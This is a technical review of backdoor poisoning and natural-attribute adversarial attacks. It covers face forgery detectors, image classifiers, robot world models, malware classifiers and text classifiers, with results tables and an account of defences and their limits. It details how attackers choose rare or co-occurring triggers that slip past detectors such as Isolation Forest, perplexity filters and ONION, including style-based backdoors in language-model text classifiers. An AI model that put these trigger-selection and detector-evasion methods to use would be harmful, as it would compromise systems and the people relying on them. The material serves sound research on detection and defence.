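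A guard who knows the trigger can spot it more easily if it is rarer. If the altered inputs are otherwise ordinary, the total variation distance (TV) rises from 0.95 for the single attribute to 0.995 for the pair. When one visitor in a thousand is an attacker, flagging everyone with the single attribute stops about 50 genuine visitors for each attacker, compared with about five if the guard flags only people with both attributes.

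A guard who doesn't know which pair to look for gains much less, because many people have some unusual pair of attributes. Suppose there are 20 independent attributes, each present in 7% of people. Any particular pair occurs in about 0.5% of people, but 41% have at least one of the 190 possible pairs, which is too many people for the guard to sensibly stop.

A backdoor is also harder to plant when its trigger is common. If 5% of 50,000 training images show the trigger, an attacker who mislabels 50 of those 2,500 images leaves 98% of them correctly labelled, and training on those works against the backdoor. This problem did not arise in *FaceHack*, where the training faces were expressionless. A training set of ordinary photographs would contain many correctly labelled smiles, so an attacker would have to outweigh their effect or use a rare kind of smile as the trigger.

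### Choosing a rare smile

*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately used rare attribute values to attack a detector that labels each face as a real photograph or a generated fake. The trigger was an unusually broad smile, which the researchers added by shifting the latent code of StyleGAN, the generator used in the earlier realism tests. They added these faces to the training data with the label "real", along with generated faces without the trigger, correctly labelled "fake".

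To find out which smiles were rare, they measured how much of each face the mouth covered. In most faces from the dataset, it covered 2.5% or less. The poisoned faces had much larger mouths, so their mouth sizes overlapped little with those of ordinary faces. The team also tried combining the smile with a younger age, because few faces in the dataset looked younger than 20.

With a poisoning rate of 2.78%, the broad smile alone succeeded on 97.7% of generated faces, and the smile with the lower age succeeded on 99.3%. A weaker smile succeeded on 86.3% alone and 95.1% with the lower age. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement from adding the lower age to the smaller overlap with ordinary faces. If broad smiles and youth are independent, the probability that a face has both is the product of their separate probabilities.

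However, adding age also made the total change larger, which alone could explain the improvement. Each attribute direction has length 1. The stronger smile was a shift of 2.5 along the smile direction, while the weaker smile combined with age was a shift of 1.5 along the smile direction and 2 along the age direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the combined shift has the same length, √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The stronger smile alone succeeded 97.7% of the time and the combination 95.1%, so this comparison gives no evidence that two attributes work better than one when the total change is the same.

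The predicted benefit for clean accuracy is also hard to see. The detector's accuracy on ordinary test images was 99.99% without an attack, 99.91% with the smile trigger and 99.84% with the smile and age change combined. The smile was already so extreme that ordinary images rarely activated the backdoor accidentally, so adding the age change could improve accuracy only slightly.

Han and colleagues also asked 22 people to pick out poisoned images. Participants suspected 13.6% of the smiling faces and 9.1% of the younger smiling faces, compared with 2.3% of clean images. These percentages match six, four and one out of 44, so each person probably judged two images of each kind. The result suggests most viewers accept the faces, but the sample is too small to show whether adding the age change made them more convincing.

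### Finding a trigger that is already in the data

An attacker who can only change labels must choose a trigger that some training images already show. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for such triggers automatically. They say the feature has to exist in the training data, images with and without it have to be easy to separate, and the feature should have little to do with the true label.

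The method trains a generator to make two versions of each image, one with the feature and one without. A discriminator keeps both versions close to genuine images, while a recognition network learns to tell them apart. All the networks also receive the true label, which makes the generator more likely to change something other than the class, such as the background. The recognition network then ranks the real training images by how strongly they show the feature. The attacker gives the highest-ranked images the target label and doesn't alter any of the images themselves.

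For most datasets, the method selected differences in colour, such as background colour for CelebA. For handwritten digits, it selected properties such as stroke thickness. These are ordinary attributes, but the attack relabels only the images with the most extreme values. Relabelling all of those images also leaves few correctly labelled examples to counteract them.

On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 45 images. With those mislabelled images in its training data, the classifier gave the target label to 98.5% of test images that the generator had altered. On CIFAR-100, the same rate produced 45.9% success, and raising it to 0.5% increased success to 92.1%.

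The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the team removed parts of the method. In the version without the recognition objective, they picked the trigger by hand and relabelled the darkest images.

| Version | Success at 1% poisoning | Success at 0.1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 98.5% |
| Without the true label | 98.9% | 85.3% |
| Darkest images as the trigger | 42.9% | 2.9% |
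| Without the discriminator | 9.0% | 1.9% |

Darkness made a poor trigger, even though it exists in the data and is easy to describe. Brightness varies smoothly, with no obvious point at which an image becomes "dark", and 45 examples may be too few to teach the model one. The trigger failed without the discriminator because the generator could make changes that no training image showed, so relabelling training images couldn't teach the classifier to react to them.

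At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points. Earlier label-only attacks reduced it more, and the average sometimes understated the loss for particular classes. One of them, FLIP, lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on the class it was meant to attack by 13.3 points.

The same concentration appeared in photographs with several labels each. When its trigger was present, an earlier attack called CIB succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the method of Xu and colleagues. But CIB also caused many more accidental errors. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks images containing an object above those without it, was 74.8% for the attacked class under CIB and 93.5% under their method.

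#### Success and rarity

Xu and colleagues prove a bound that explains why a trigger must resemble the relabelled images:

success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

Here δ is the share of images like the relabelled ones that the model fails to give the target label, and ε is the TV distance between those images and the altered test images. If δ is 2% and ε is 10%, the attack succeeds at least 88% of the time. In practice ε may be close to 1, because a generator leaves traces that real photographs lack. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the attack can still succeed if the classifier ignores those traces.

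The same property of TV limits how ordinary the altered inputs can be. Suppose a backdoored model gives the target label to a share *a* of genuine inputs from other classes. Then

success rate ≤ *a* + TV,

where TV now compares altered inputs with those genuine ones. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time and *a* is 1%, TV is at least 0.89. A backdoor can't be reliable, rarely go off by accident and also leave the altered inputs statistically ordinary. In the attack by Xu and colleagues, if every altered image looks like the most extreme 0.1% of the data, TV is about 0.999, even though each image might pass for a genuine photograph.

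This limit doesn't give the defender a practical detector, because genuine photographs of the target also get the target label. The defender would still have to work out which photographs had been given that label wrongly.

### When the model can't recognise the trigger

A model may struggle to recognise a trigger that an ideal detector would find easily. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies this in world models, which turn camera images into latent codes and predict how the codes change after each action. Another program uses these predictions to choose a simulated robot's next action. The attacker supplies the world model and intends the trigger to make that program choose a particular action.

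The table compares several triggers on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a goal. The clean model succeeded 81% of the time. The last column shows how closely the robot's action matched the attacker's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

| Trigger | Success without the trigger | Match with the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 78% | 0.95 |
| Different colour for the arm | 74% | 0.95 |
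| Blue tint over the scene | 74% | 0.98 |
| Noise of up to 32/255 | 81% | 0.96 |
| Noise of up to 8/255 | 45% | 0.91 |

The faintest noise still worked as a trigger, steering 95% of the steps on which it was present, but the model's ordinary behaviour became unreliable. The 45% figure had a standard deviation of almost 40 points, so results varied widely between training runs. Riaño and colleagues explain that the encoder, which turns images into codes, couldn't distinguish noisy images from clean ones. Training it to send noisy images to a special code probably disturbed the codes of clean images too. This resembles accidental activation by a common smile, except that the clean images here didn't contain the trigger.

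Without the part of the training that pulls triggered images towards the special code, a faint noise trigger steered only 12% of steps, while the red patch still steered 65%. The rest of the model could learn from the visible patch, but the faint noise depended on the encoder.

The change in the arm's colour is the trigger closest to a single meaningful attribute, and it worked about as well as the patch. These results come from simulated control, with an attacker who could design the training objective. An attacker who can only mislabel photographs is less able to make a model respond to a faint difference.

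### Do poisoned images form a separate cluster?

A defender who has the training data can look for images that the network gives the same label for different reasons. Suppose some photographs with a given label show one person and the rest show other people smiling. The network may recognise the first group by the face and the second by the smile, and so represent the two groups differently in its later layers. Many defences rely on this difference, which researchers call latent separability.

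*FaceHack* tests one such defence, spectral signatures, which finds the direction along which the network's representations vary most and checks whether poisoned images lie at one end. Images with the slightly open mouth had an average position of 42.7, well outside the range of 1.6 to 26.0 for genuine images. Makeup was just outside its corresponding range, and the other six triggers were within theirs.

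The team also compared the distance between poisoned and genuine images under the target label with the smallest distance between two genuine groups. For the open-mouth trigger, the first distance was much larger than the second (16.7 against 7.1). The team treats this trigger as the only separable one, although the first distance was also slightly larger for the young-age filter (5.8 against 5.6). For most of the triggers, the poisoned and genuine images were too mixed for this method to separate.

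Xu and colleagues reached a similar result with their unaltered but mislabelled images, which didn't form a visible cluster when the team reduced the network's representations to a two-dimensional map. The altered test images occupied a smaller region. The team attributes this to the mislabelled images showing the feature weakly and to varying degrees, while the generator adds it strongly at test time. They acknowledge that the map can't prove the groups are inseparable, since groups that overlap on it may differ in a direction it leaves out.

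In this attack, a known direction separates the mislabelled images from the rest. The attacker chose the images that the recognition network scored highest, so anyone with that network could sort the data by score and find them at the top. A defender without the network doesn't know the direction, and so faces the harder problem described in the earlier discussion of sparse signals.

### Does removing the trigger remove the backdoor?

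Suppose a defender discovers that a smile sets off the backdoor and retrains the model on smiling faces with their correct labels. The model may still react to something related, because it learned whatever distinguished the poisoned examples, which may be broader than the smile the attacker intended or different from it.

Han and colleagues had to include correctly labelled generated faces in their own attack to guard against this. Without them, the detector tended to call all of the attacker's generated faces real, with or without the smile, apparently because it had learned to react to traces of the generator. Retraining such a model on smiling faces would address the wrong feature.

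The label-only attack also shows that a backdoor can be planted with one kind of input and triggered by another. Its classifier learned from real photographs and then reacted to generated versions with a stronger form of the feature. Removing the mislabelled photographs before training would prevent the backdoor, but a defender who found them afterwards wouldn't know all the kinds of images that trigger it. Sarkar and colleagues ask whether a model trained on the smile filter would react to a natural smile, but leave the question to later work.

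Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small pattern that makes the model give images from every class the same label. Of the eight triggers in *FaceHack*, it identified the correct target label only for raised eyebrows, and the pattern it found worked on only 10% of images. Training the model to ignore that pattern would be unlikely to stop the model reacting to raised eyebrows.

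Riaño and colleagues found more direct evidence that other patterns can reach the same hidden response. A search that was given the attacker's chosen code could find small changes that moved clean images towards it. Similarity to that code reached 0.51 to 0.89 in poisoned models but only 0.03 to 0.20 in clean ones. A real defender wouldn't know the code, and without it the search couldn't reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

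Much of the harm can also remain after the model's response to the original trigger weakens. After the team retrained the poisoned arm model on clean data, the trigger steered 39% of steps instead of 95%. But the arm completed its task only 8% of the time with the trigger present, compared with 81% without it. A defender who measured only how often the trigger steered the arm would have greatly overestimated the repair's success.

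## Does the idea carry over to software files and text?

The idea carries over to both software files and text, though the measurements are clearest for software. A malware classifier works from a table of named features, so researchers can count how many an attack changes and look up how often genuine files have the same values. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) set the same 17 features in every attack on one dataset and varied only the values. In their stronger setting, the success rate ranged from 43% to 99%, and the share of altered files caught by a standard detector ranged from none to all. In text, the attribute is a trait of style, which is much harder to count.

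### What replaces the latent code

Many malware classifiers label a program malicious or benign based on properties such as its size, without running it. EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs, describes each one by 2,351 numbers.

An attacker can't set these numbers freely. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found only 35 that they could edit directly. The rest come from hashing, which condenses data such as all the text in a program into a fixed set of counts and is very hard to reverse. Some of the 35 depend on each other, as a total depends on its parts, and removing those left 17. In the notation used for faces, d is 2,351 and k is at most 17, and both numbers are exact.

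The altered program also has to work. Severi and colleagues tried to add a trigger to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran them in an isolated environment. They could alter 75 of the benign programs, and all 75 still behaved harmlessly. Of the malicious programs, 47 still behaved maliciously, compared with 93 before the change. Most of the failed alterations were in programs already larger than the file size the trigger required.

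This test checks whether the true label is unchanged, as human judges do for faces. The success rates below for Windows programs are based only on the classifier's output, so they don't exclude malicious programs that the trigger makes harmless.

### Backdoors made of a few features

Security companies often train their classifiers on files from services that accept programs from anyone. Antivirus engines label those files, so an attacker can supply programs but can't choose their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to benign programs, which keep their correct label, so that the trained classifier will label malicious programs with the same trigger as benign.

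Severi and colleagues tested this on 600,000 EMBER files, half of them malicious, using two classifiers, one that combined 100 decision trees and one neural network. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, to choose features that strongly influenced the classifier. For "independent" triggers, they chose each feature's value separately. For "combined" triggers, they used values that already occur together in benign programs. The table shows the share of malicious programs that got past the classifier when 1% of the files (6,000) were poisoned.

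| Features in the trigger | Trees, independent | Trees, combined | Network, independent | Network, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 46% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 8 | 97% | 76% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 89% |
| 32 | Not reported | Not reported | 80% | 95% |
| 128 | Not reported | Not reported | 98% | 99% |

In every column, success rose with the number of features, and accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed. Eight of the 2,351 features were enough for the trees, but the network needed many more. This may be because a decision tree tests one feature at a time and can let a single feature decide the result.

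However, the attacks in the table could use any feature, including those that nobody can edit in a real program. With only the 17 editable features, independent triggers succeeded 41% to 44% of the time against the trees, while the combined trigger succeeded only 17% of the time against the trees and 15% against the network. Severi and colleagues report that doubling the poisoning rate largely made up for this restriction in attacks on the trees.

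The attack also worked on other kinds of file. With combined triggers of 30 features, it succeeded 79% of the time on PDF documents at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and 57% of the time on Android apps at 2%.

#### Which altered files stood out

The team then tried to find the altered files in the training data. Their most successful detector, Isolation Forest, flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. When the attack targeted the trees, the detector removed all 6,000 files with an independent trigger, along with about 11,000 of the roughly 300,000 genuine benign files. Retraining on the remaining files reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

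Against the combined trigger, the detector removed only 204 of the 6,000 altered files (3.4%), compared with 3.0% of the genuine benign files, so it did barely better than picking files at random. In the same test for the neural network, it removed 2.9% of the altered files and about 4.5% of the genuine ones.

The detector's successes against independent triggers also depended on examining only the 32 most influential features, chosen on the assumption that an attacker would use those. When it examined all the features, it caught about 1% of the altered files. A few unusual values are hard to detect among thousands of ordinary ones, as with the sparse signals discussed earlier.

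Because the features are explicit, we can also count how many genuine files match a trigger. Severi and colleagues found that an independent trigger with more than three or four features matched no genuine files, while a combined trigger with as many as 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands.

Suppose 1,000 of the 300,000 benign files match a combined trigger. The total variation distance between altered and genuine files is then at least about 0.997, because every altered file has the trigger but only one genuine file in 300 does. Adding the trigger to 6,000 more files would make the combination seven times as common. A defender could detect this increase by comparing counts with an older, trusted collection, but would first have to guess which combination to count. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 features from 32, even before considering their values.

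The same count would be much harder for faces, because someone would have to measure every attribute in thousands of photographs. Han and colleagues measured only mouth size.

### The same features with different values

Utomo and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing the values. They used two versions of EMBER, with 17 trigger features in the 2018 version and 19 in the 2024 version. All the classifiers were decision trees, and the poisoning rate was 1%. The table shows the results for six of the strategies when the team put the trigger into benign files that resembled malware. "Caught" is the share of altered training files that Isolation Forest flagged when set to flag 2% of the data.

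| Values in the trigger | 2018 success | 2018 caught | 2024 success | 2024 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Common values with little influence | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Combined trigger of Severi and colleagues | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
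| Values from a typical benign file | 42.7% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack on a given dataset changed the same number of features, so that number can't explain the differences. This is good evidence for the earlier conclusion that detectability depends on more than how many attributes change.

The strategy in the second row favours common values, yet the detector caught almost all the altered files. The strategy chooses each value separately, so it can produce a combination that no genuine program has. Altered files were much harder to detect when a strategy kept values together as they occur in benign files.

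The most ordinary triggers were also the least successful, but success did not fall evenly as triggers became more ordinary. In the 2018 data, switching from the rarest values to the combined trigger lowered success by 11 percentage points and detection from 100% to zero. Switching from the combined trigger to the values of a typical benign file lowered success by another 44 points without reducing detection, which was already zero.

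Utomo and colleagues consider the strategies in the third and fourth rows the best compromise. In the 2018 data, though, the older combined trigger outperformed the fourth row's strategy on both measures. The ranking of the middle rows is uncertain because the team repeated each experiment only three times and some success rates varied a lot. The 79.3% and 72.3% figures have standard deviations of 19 and 18 points.

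The choice of files to alter sometimes mattered more than the values. When the team picked benign files from the 2024 data at random, no strategy succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. Files that resemble malware are closer to the classifier's boundary, so putting the trigger in them affects its answers more.

Success and detection were measured separately. The 98% or 99% success rate in the first two rows applies if the defender removes nothing. If Isolation Forest first removed every altered file, the model would have no backdoor to learn.

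Utomo and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, a clustering method, which caught 27% to 44% of the files altered by their two favoured strategies. They don't report how many benign files it removed. In Severi and colleagues' tests, which used different settings, HDBSCAN removed 27% of the files with a combined trigger and 38% of the genuine benign ones, so catching 27% to 44% may be no better than chance. Utomo and colleagues also altered only the feature tables, not working programs.

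### A trigger that protects one family

Because a malware author has little reason to protect anybody else's malware, *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a trigger designed to work only in combination with traits that the author's own programs already share. In tests on about 150,000 Android apps at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, covering ten malware families, the trigger protected 74% to 98% of the chosen family, compared with 9% to 66% of other malware. It was least selective for families that closely resembled other malware.

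This selectivity limits accidental activation and makes the backdoor harder to find in the finished model. The team tested this with MNTD, a defence that trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MNTD scored 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor on the same Android data and at most 0.56 against the selective one.

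MNTD also scored 0.92 against Severi and colleagues' combined trigger on Windows files at a 4% poisoning rate. An attack can therefore hide its files among genuine training data and still leave a clear trace in the model.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* also shows that whether a trigger has "few" features depends on what it is compared with. The triggers had 17 to 47 features, a small share of the 10,000 possible, but a typical app in the dataset has only about 50, so the largest triggers could almost double an app's count. Yang and colleagues consider this unremarkable, since some benign apps have as many as 182.

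The team put triggers into real apps by inserting pieces of code from benign apps, and each piece could bring extra features with it. One trigger grew from 23 features to 53 this way, much like entanglement in a latent code. In the three families tested, the triggers in real apps still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time.

### Natural-sounding phrases

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. But the likelihood of text is convenient to test, because a language model gives each word a probability p based on the words before it. If the average of −ln p over the words is L, the text's perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each word was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 50 equally likely words. A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is above a chosen value.

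Such a filter could easily catch early text attacks because they added strings of unrelated words. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for phrases that read more like English. (This is a different group from the one that generated handwritten digits in 2018.) They searched a text generator's latent codes, staying near those that produce ordinary text. The search could change the whole code, so it wasn't limited to a few attributes. The result is a test-time trigger, a single phrase that the attacker puts in front of any input.

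The attack was somewhat weaker when its wording sounded natural. A natural-sounding eight-word phrase lowered a classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%, while unrelated words lowered it to 2.9%. On positive reviews, the natural phrase lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0%, and the unrelated words lowered it to 15.5%.

The study reports the average loss L under GPT-2, a language model, but not how many texts a filter would catch. On film reviews, the natural phrases had a loss closer to that of genuine text than the unrelated words did. In a second task, which used pairs of sentences, their loss was lower than that of the original text, so a perplexity filter would tend to flag genuine sentences first. But the team had used GPT-2's loss to choose among candidate phrases, which makes this a favourable test for the attack. The phrases might have been less probable under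 a different language model.

People were stricter, judging 44% of the texts with natural phrases to be natural, compared with 23% of those with unrelated words and 83% of genuine texts.

Some of the apparent success in the second task may also come from changes to the true label. The classifier had to decide whether the first sentence in a pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on supported pairs fell from 89.8% to zero when Song and colleagues added a phrase to the second sentence. If the phrase makes a new claim, the first sentence no longer supports all of the second, and the classifier's new answer may be right. The human raters judged only whether the text sounded natural, so their ratings don't show whether the label changed.

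Natural sentences can also work as backdoor triggers. Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, reports 100% success with them on film reviews. A grammar checker found almost all the meaningless triggers from earlier work, but Sun gives no detection rate for the natural ones.

### Style and sentence structure

The way a text is written can also trigger a backdoor. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compares triggers that impose a whole style or a fixed sentence structure with triggers that use only one trait of the same style. A large language model rewrote film reviews to show the trait. The attack was meant to be clean-label, with a poisoning rate of 5%.

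In the table, "right label" is the share of altered texts whose label matched their sentiment according to seven student annotators. "Missed" is the share of judgements in which the annotators failed to pick out an altered text. The last column is the average change in perplexity under GPT-2.

| Trigger | Success | Right label | Missed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | 96% | 69% | 22% | −123 |
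| Fixed sentence structure | 81% | 18% | 38% | −197 |
| One trait of those sentences | 99.8% | 100% | 64% | −195 |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 87% | 36% | −271 |
| One trait of biblical style | 99.7% | 93% | 45% | −257 |
| Social-media style | 96% | 100% | 54% | −245 |
| One trait of social-media style | 97% | 100% | 64% | −143 |
| Plain paraphrase | 11% | 100% | 94% | −267 |
| One trait of the paraphrases | 83% | 100% | 76% | −290 |

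This compares one attribute with many fairly directly. For the biblical and social-media styles, the single trait succeeded as often as the whole style, and annotators missed it more often. But the evidence that the single trait is harder to notice is modest, because each percentage comes from 140 judgements of 20 texts, and the gaps of 9 and 10 points could be due to chance.

The gap for sentence structure is much larger, but in that case the original rewriting often lost the meaning of the review. Only 18% of those texts matched their label, so the attack depended partly on mislabelled data. The comparison therefore tests the quality of the rewriting as well as the number of traits.

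Asking a language model to change one trait of a text may change others too. You and Lowd also used LISA, a tool that scores a text on 768 readable traits, to find rare ones that could serve as triggers. The same tool could measure how many traits a rewrite changes, giving a count closer to the exact ones available for software.

The annotators rarely noticed plain paraphrases, but the paraphrases worked poorly as a trigger, presumably because they gave the classifier too little to recognise. A single trait taken from the paraphrases was easier to notice but worked as a trigger far more often.

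Single traits were also harder to remove from the training data. CUBE, a defence that looks for clusters in the training texts, reduced the success rate of attacks using the biblical style from 99.6% to 6%, but reduced the rate for attacks using a single trait of that style only from 99.7% to 44%.

Perplexity fell on average for all nine attacks, so a filter that flags improbable text would tend to flag the genuine reviews rather than the altered ones. Film reviews in this dataset are often clipped fragments, which may be why GPT-2 assigned the originals lower probability than the altered versions. You and Lowd also report that ONION, a defence that deletes words which raise a text's perplexity, failed to reduce the attacks' success. Deleting single words is poorly suited to removing a trait that runs through a whole sentence.

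A filter could instead flag unusually low perplexity, which is common in machine-written text. It might catch many of these rewrites, but it would also flag honest reviews that had been tidied with a language model.

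## Which defences lower the success rate?

Training a classifier on attribute changes makes similar attacks succeed less often, and usually reduces accuracy on genuine photographs only slightly or not at all. Training on pixel noise gives much less protection against attribute changes and can even make some of them more effective. In the most detailed test on face recognition, training on edited faces roughly halved the success rate of moderate edits to one set of photographs, but the strongest edits still worked about half the time.

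### Why training on pixel noise isn't enough

Adversarial training on pixel noise teaches a classifier to keep its answer when no pixel value moves by more than ε. Adding an attribute usually makes a much larger change. For the earlier photograph of 120,000 numbers, with ε set to four steps out of 255, the longest permitted perturbation moves every number by four steps, so its Euclidean length is 4 × √120,000, or about 1,390. If a pair of glasses changes 3,600 of the numbers by 100 steps each, the length is 100 × √3,600, or 6,000.

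Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial noise moves an input off the data manifold almost at right angles, whereas changing an attribute moves it along the manifold. A classifier can learn to ignore movement off the manifold and remain just as sensitive to movement along it.

Qiu and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on pixel noise. Its accuracy was 46.7% when they attacked it with pixel noise and 10% when they used their attribute-based attack. On CIFAR-10, *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on pixel noise were more prone than ordinary classifiers to large drops in accuracy under latent changes.

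Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, compared coarse and fine changes by altering the values inside different layers of BigGAN, an image generator. Early layers control coarse features such as the shape of a building, and late layers control fine ones such as the texture of a brick. The table shows the average size of the change that made each classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

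| Classifier | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel noise (ℓ2 limit) | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel noise (ℓ∞ limit) | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet, no adversarial training | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

After training on pixel noise, ResNet-50 withstood fine changes 14 to 19 times as large as before, but it could withstand coarse changes only about a third as large as before. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained to ignore fine noise has to rely more on coarse features, which makes it more vulnerable to changes in those features.

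The exact sizes are uncertain because the search didn't always find the smallest change. For three of the four classifiers, it made a larger change when it could alter all the layers than when it could alter only the middle ones, even though the smaller middle-layer change was available in both cases.

Defences proven to work against small pixel changes can also fail against latent changes. Poursaeed and colleagues tested their StyleGAN images on a classifier with such a certified defence. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% after changes to fine detail and 21.7% after changes to style. The proof is still valid because it never covered changes this large, although they say that their attack breaks the defence.

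### Training on the worst attribute change

The natural remedy is to train on attribute changes instead. In the earlier notation, the aim is to find the classifier settings θ that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

max L(f_θ(g(z + m ⊙ ζ)), y),

where the maximum is over every permitted change ζ. Training repeats four steps:

1. Find a latent code z that reproduces the training photograph.
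2. Search the permitted attribute changes for the one that raises the classifier's loss the most.
3. Decode the changed code into an image.
4. Adjust the classifier to give this image the photograph's original label.

The search has to run again during training, because each adjustment to the classifier can alter which change is worst. The original label also has to remain correct for the changed input, or step 4 trains the classifier on a wrong label.

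In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) change only StyleGAN's fine styles, which mainly control colour and which they assume don't affect the label. For each photograph, their method tries up to five random fine styles. It adjusts each one to raise the loss, but keeps every value within 0.03 of its starting point.

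They tested classifiers for smiling and three other attributes on unaltered CelebA photographs, so the results don't show how often an attack would still succeed. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy on all four attributes by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. For smiling, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. Training on random fine styles helped less and lowered accuracy on one attribute. Training on pixel noise of up to 8/255 lowered accuracy on all four, by 0.9 to 4.1 points.

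In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on their own StyleGAN images and, for comparison, on images from the 2018 attack by Song and colleagues. They measured accuracy with and without an attack.

| Source of the altered images | Data | Clean accuracy before and after | Accuracy under attack before and after |
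|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Scenes | 88.9% → 89.5% | 0% → 78.4% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Faces | 95.7% → 96.2% | 0% → 83.6% |
| Song and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 99.5% → 98.2% | 12.8% → 84.5% |
| Song and colleagues | House numbers | 97.8% → 96.4% | 14.9% → 86.4% |
| Song and colleagues | Faces | 98.0% → 96.9% | 16.2% → 85.9% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack in every case, but clean accuracy rose only with the StyleGAN images. Poursaeed and colleagues left out any image that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because such images tended to be unrealistic. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy with the non-StyleGAN images to those images' lower quality. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since human raters in the original study had rejected the intended label for 9% to 16% of similar images.

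The paper doesn't make clear whether the team ran the attack again on the retrained classifiers. If they reused the old images, the last column overstates the protection, because a new search might find changes that still work.

### StyleAT

In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a defence, StyleAT, that trains face-recognition networks on images from a new attack called BoundStyle. They attacked the retrained networks directly.

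#### The attack and the training

BoundStyle finds a StyleGAN3 code *l* that reproduces a photograph, then fine-tunes the generator to improve the match. It looks for a change δ that minimises

sim(F(G(*l* + δ)), F(x_e)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ β.

Here G is the generator, F is the network that turns a face into a list of features, and x_e is the photograph the system has on file for the same person. The similarity, sim, is high when the two lists of features match. The attack succeeds if sim drops below the level at which the system accepts two faces as the same person. A larger β allows a stronger edit.

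The attack can change the whole code, so it isn't limited to a few attributes. But the most common kinds of change it made were recognisable: ageing, lighting and nose shape, a younger appearance, head pose, and the width of the face.

BoundStyle takes about 8 seconds per image, compared with 79 for DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model. Even 8 seconds is too slow for training on 52,269 pairs of photographs, so StyleAT uses a weaker version of BoundStyle with 3 search steps instead of 30. StyleAT trains the model on clean faces, edited faces, and edited faces with added pixel noise. It makes each face's features more similar to those of another photograph of the same person and less similar to those of the closest-looking stranger in the batch.

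#### Success rates before and after

Seven undefended networks (SwinT, LightCNN, MobileFaceNet, RepVGG, ResNet, MagFace and ArcFace) recognised 97% to 100% of unaltered pairs. When attacked at β = 3, they recognised an average of about 46% of pairs from LFW and 37% from VGG-Face, two collections of photographs.

StyleAT was applied to ResNet and RepVGG. The table shows how often attacks with full knowledge of the network made it reject a matching pair. DiffPrivate, which StyleAT did not use in training, has its own strength scale from 1 to 6.

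| Photographs and network | BoundStyle, β = 2 | BoundStyle, β = 3 | DiffPrivate, strength 4 | DiffPrivate, strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ResNet | 29.2% → 15.7% | 60.5% → 49.3% | 28.2% → 13.4% | 66.2% → 52.8% |
| LFW, RepVGG | 30.6% → 15.3% | 59.5% → 45.7% | 27.3% → 7.4% | 62.0% → 50.0% |
| VGG-Face, ResNet | 40.4% → 34.6% | 65.4% → 64.7% | 69.7% → 58.1% | 82.6% → 81.9% |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | 39.7% → 30.1% | 68.0% → 64.3% | 67.7% → 56.8% | 82.6% → 79.4% |

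StyleAT helped much more on LFW than on VGG-Face, where it barely affected the strongest attacks. The samples were small (216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face), and on VGG-Face the confidence intervals with and without StyleAT overlapped at every attack strength.

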